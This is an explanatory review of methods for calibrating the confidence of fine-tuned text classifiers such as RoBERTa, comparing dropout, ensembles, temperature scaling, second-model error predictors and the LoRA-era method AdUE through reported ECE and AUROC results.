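Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles both average several sets of probabilities for the same text. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal values during fine-tuning (10% in Kong and colleagues' set-up), and developers normally turn it off afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs each text through the network several times. An ensemble runs the text through several separately fine-tuned networks.

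Averaging lowers confidence mainly when the predictions disagree. Suppose four of the shop's five classifiers give the label "delivery" a probability of 0.98 and the fifth gives it 0.01. The average is 0.79, which is a useful warning. If all five give 0.98, the average is also 0.98, even if all five are wrong.

Xiao and colleagues compared these methods with temperature scaling on five kinds of pre-trained model. Temperature scaling reduced ECE most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes and then ensembles of five. A fourth method, which treats the weights of the last layer as random and averages 50 passes, made ECE worse. The reductions were larger on new sources, where there was more error to remove. Dropout failed notably on one of these sources, HellaSWAG, where it made the models slightly more accurate but also more confident, and usually overconfident.

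Xiao and colleagues suggest that ensembles help less with fine-tuned models than in older research because every member starts from the same pre-trained network. The members differ only in things like the starting weights of the added classification layer and the order of the training texts, so they may make the same mistakes. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and doing so would require separately pre-trained networks.

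Chen and colleagues' results fit that explanation. Their RoBERTa ensembles had almost the same ECE as a single model on MNLI (9.7 against 9.5 points), HANS (40.4 against 39.7) and ANLI (60.5 against 61.1). The ensembles' average confidence on MNLI was also almost the same (96.3% against 96.2%), and it would have been noticeably lower if their members had often disagreed.

Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal had somewhat better results with ensembles of only two RoBERTa models. They also tested a version of temperature scaling that learns values instead of using one fixed temperature, which adds about 600,000 parameters. The table gives average ECE over their GLUE tasks and over different datasets of the same type.

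| Method | ECE, same dataset | ECE, other datasets | Networks to run per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single RoBERTa | 5.8 | 19.3 | 1 |
| Ensemble of two | 6.1 | 16.6 | 2 |
| Learned temperatures | 4.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Both | 4.5 | 15.4 | 2 |
| Both, distilled into one network | 4.9 | 15.5 | 1 |

The last row uses distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the probabilities of an existing system instead of fitting only the hard labels. It keeps most of the benefit while running one network instead of two, though training takes about three times as much compute as for one model. The average Brier score on other datasets also fell slightly, from 29.0 to 27.2, which could come from better confidence levels or better ranking. An average ECE above 15 points is still a large error for any of these methods.

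### A second model to check the first

Temperature scaling and smoothing lower confidence in both right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues tried to separate right answers from wrong ones with a second model. They ran the classifier on held-out texts and recorded whether each prediction was right. They then trained a second model to label each prediction true or false, given the text and the prediction, and used its probability for "true" in place of the classifier's confidence.

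The classifier in the table is RoBERTa, trained on Amazon food reviews and also tested on film reviews from SST-5. The second model is either a separate T5 or a small network whose only input is the classifier's internal vectors. The first two columns for each dataset give average confidence in right and wrong answers.

| Method | Amazon: right (%) | Amazon: wrong (%) | Amazon: ECE | SST-5: right (%) | SST-5: wrong (%) | SST-5: ECE |
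|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 98.9 | 90.8 | 7.3 | 96.1 | 90.1 | 24.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.3 | 73.6 | 2.0 | 81.6 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Label smoothing | 89.4 | 78.8 | 6.7 | 85.6 | 80.3 | 14.2 |
| Ensemble | 98.9 | 89.9 | 6.5 | 95.8 | 88.9 | 24.2 |
| Small network on internal vectors | 95.1 | 95.3 | 9.1 | 83.8 | 83.0 | 22.2 |
| Separate T5 | 78.8 | 3.7 | 19.3 | 38.3 | 17.5 | 45.9 |

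The separate T5 distinguishes right answers from wrong ones far better than any other method on Amazon reviews, and it keeps part of that advantage on film reviews. The small network barely distinguishes them. Training the classifier itself to also predict whether its answers are right worked about as well as using the separate T5, so Chen and colleagues attribute the success to learning from recorded mistakes rather than to any special ability of a model to judge itself.

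However, the T5's confidence levels are badly wrong. On film reviews, its average confidence was 32%, while the classifier was right 70% of the time. This 38-point gap is severe underconfidence, although Chen and colleagues suggest that low confidence on unfamiliar text may be reasonable.

Part of the cause is probably that Chen and colleagues balanced the second model's training data so that half the classifier's predictions were right and half were wrong, although the classifier was right on about 91% of Amazon reviews. A model trained on balanced data gives 0.5 when nothing in the text indicates whether the classifier is right, but the correct figure would be 0.91. Adding ln(a / (1 − a)) to the second model's logit, where a is the classifier's accuracy, corrects for this on familiar text without changing the ranking. Chen and colleagues use the raw probability without this correction.

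On text that fits no class, the separate T5 lowered confidence more than the standard remedies did. After training on SST-2, its average confidence was 23% on random words and 64% on sentences from novels. With K classes, its confidence can fall below 1/K because it can reject all of them. It was less reliable on difficult text to which the classes still apply. On ANLI, its confidence was higher for wrong answers (39%) than for right ones (25%), though ordinary confidence is also higher for wrong answers there.

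The approach also uses many labels. For Amazon reviews, 78,741 held-out texts were available to build the second model's data, more than three times the 24,000 used to train the classifier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with limited labels would have to decide how to divide them between the two models.

### Recent methods for LoRA models

Developers now often fine-tune an encoder through LoRA instead of updating all its weights. The alternatives to LoRA tested in *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) reduced RoBERTa-large's expected calibration error (ECE) on a new natural language inference dataset, so they brought its confidence closer to its accuracy under a domain shift. Zabolotnyi and colleagues (2025) designed AdUE to better rank predictions by how likely they are to be correct.

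AdUE keeps the fine-tuned classifier fixed and trains a copy of its last layer to predict whether the classifier is wrong. The copy's estimate of the chance of error is one minus a smooth version of the highest probability:

SmoothMax = (1/λ) · log Σᵢ exp(λpᵢ)

When λ is large, this is close to the ordinary maximum, but it lets training adjust all the class probabilities, not just the highest. The loss rewards correct predictions of error. Two other terms keep the new estimates close to the original confidence and the new weights close to the original weights, so that the copy doesn't overfit.

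Zabolotnyi and colleagues measured how well the estimates rank wrong answers below right ones, averaging five runs. The table gives AUROC in percent for the two encoders they tested.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, AdUE | ELECTRA, ordinary | ELECTRA, AdUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 75.1 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Newsgroups | 84.8 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 84.9 |
| SST-2 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
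| SST-5 | 60.9 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| ToxiGen | 74.3 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 75.2 |

The gains are at most 1.6 points, and several are smaller than the variation between runs. The improvement is clearest on the newsgroups, because results there varied by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. On SST-2, the Mahalanobis distance ranked errors better than AdUE did for both encoders.

AdUE is trained on the classifier's predictions for its training examples, and a classifier that has nearly memorized those examples makes few mistakes to learn from. Zabolotnyi and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias AdUE's estimates when the classifier is overconfident. They claim better-calibrated confidence in the abstract, but their main results measure only how well the estimates rank errors on in-distribution text. Fitting a temperature to AdUE's estimates on held-out data could correct their overall level, and the effect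 on ECE would be easy to measure.
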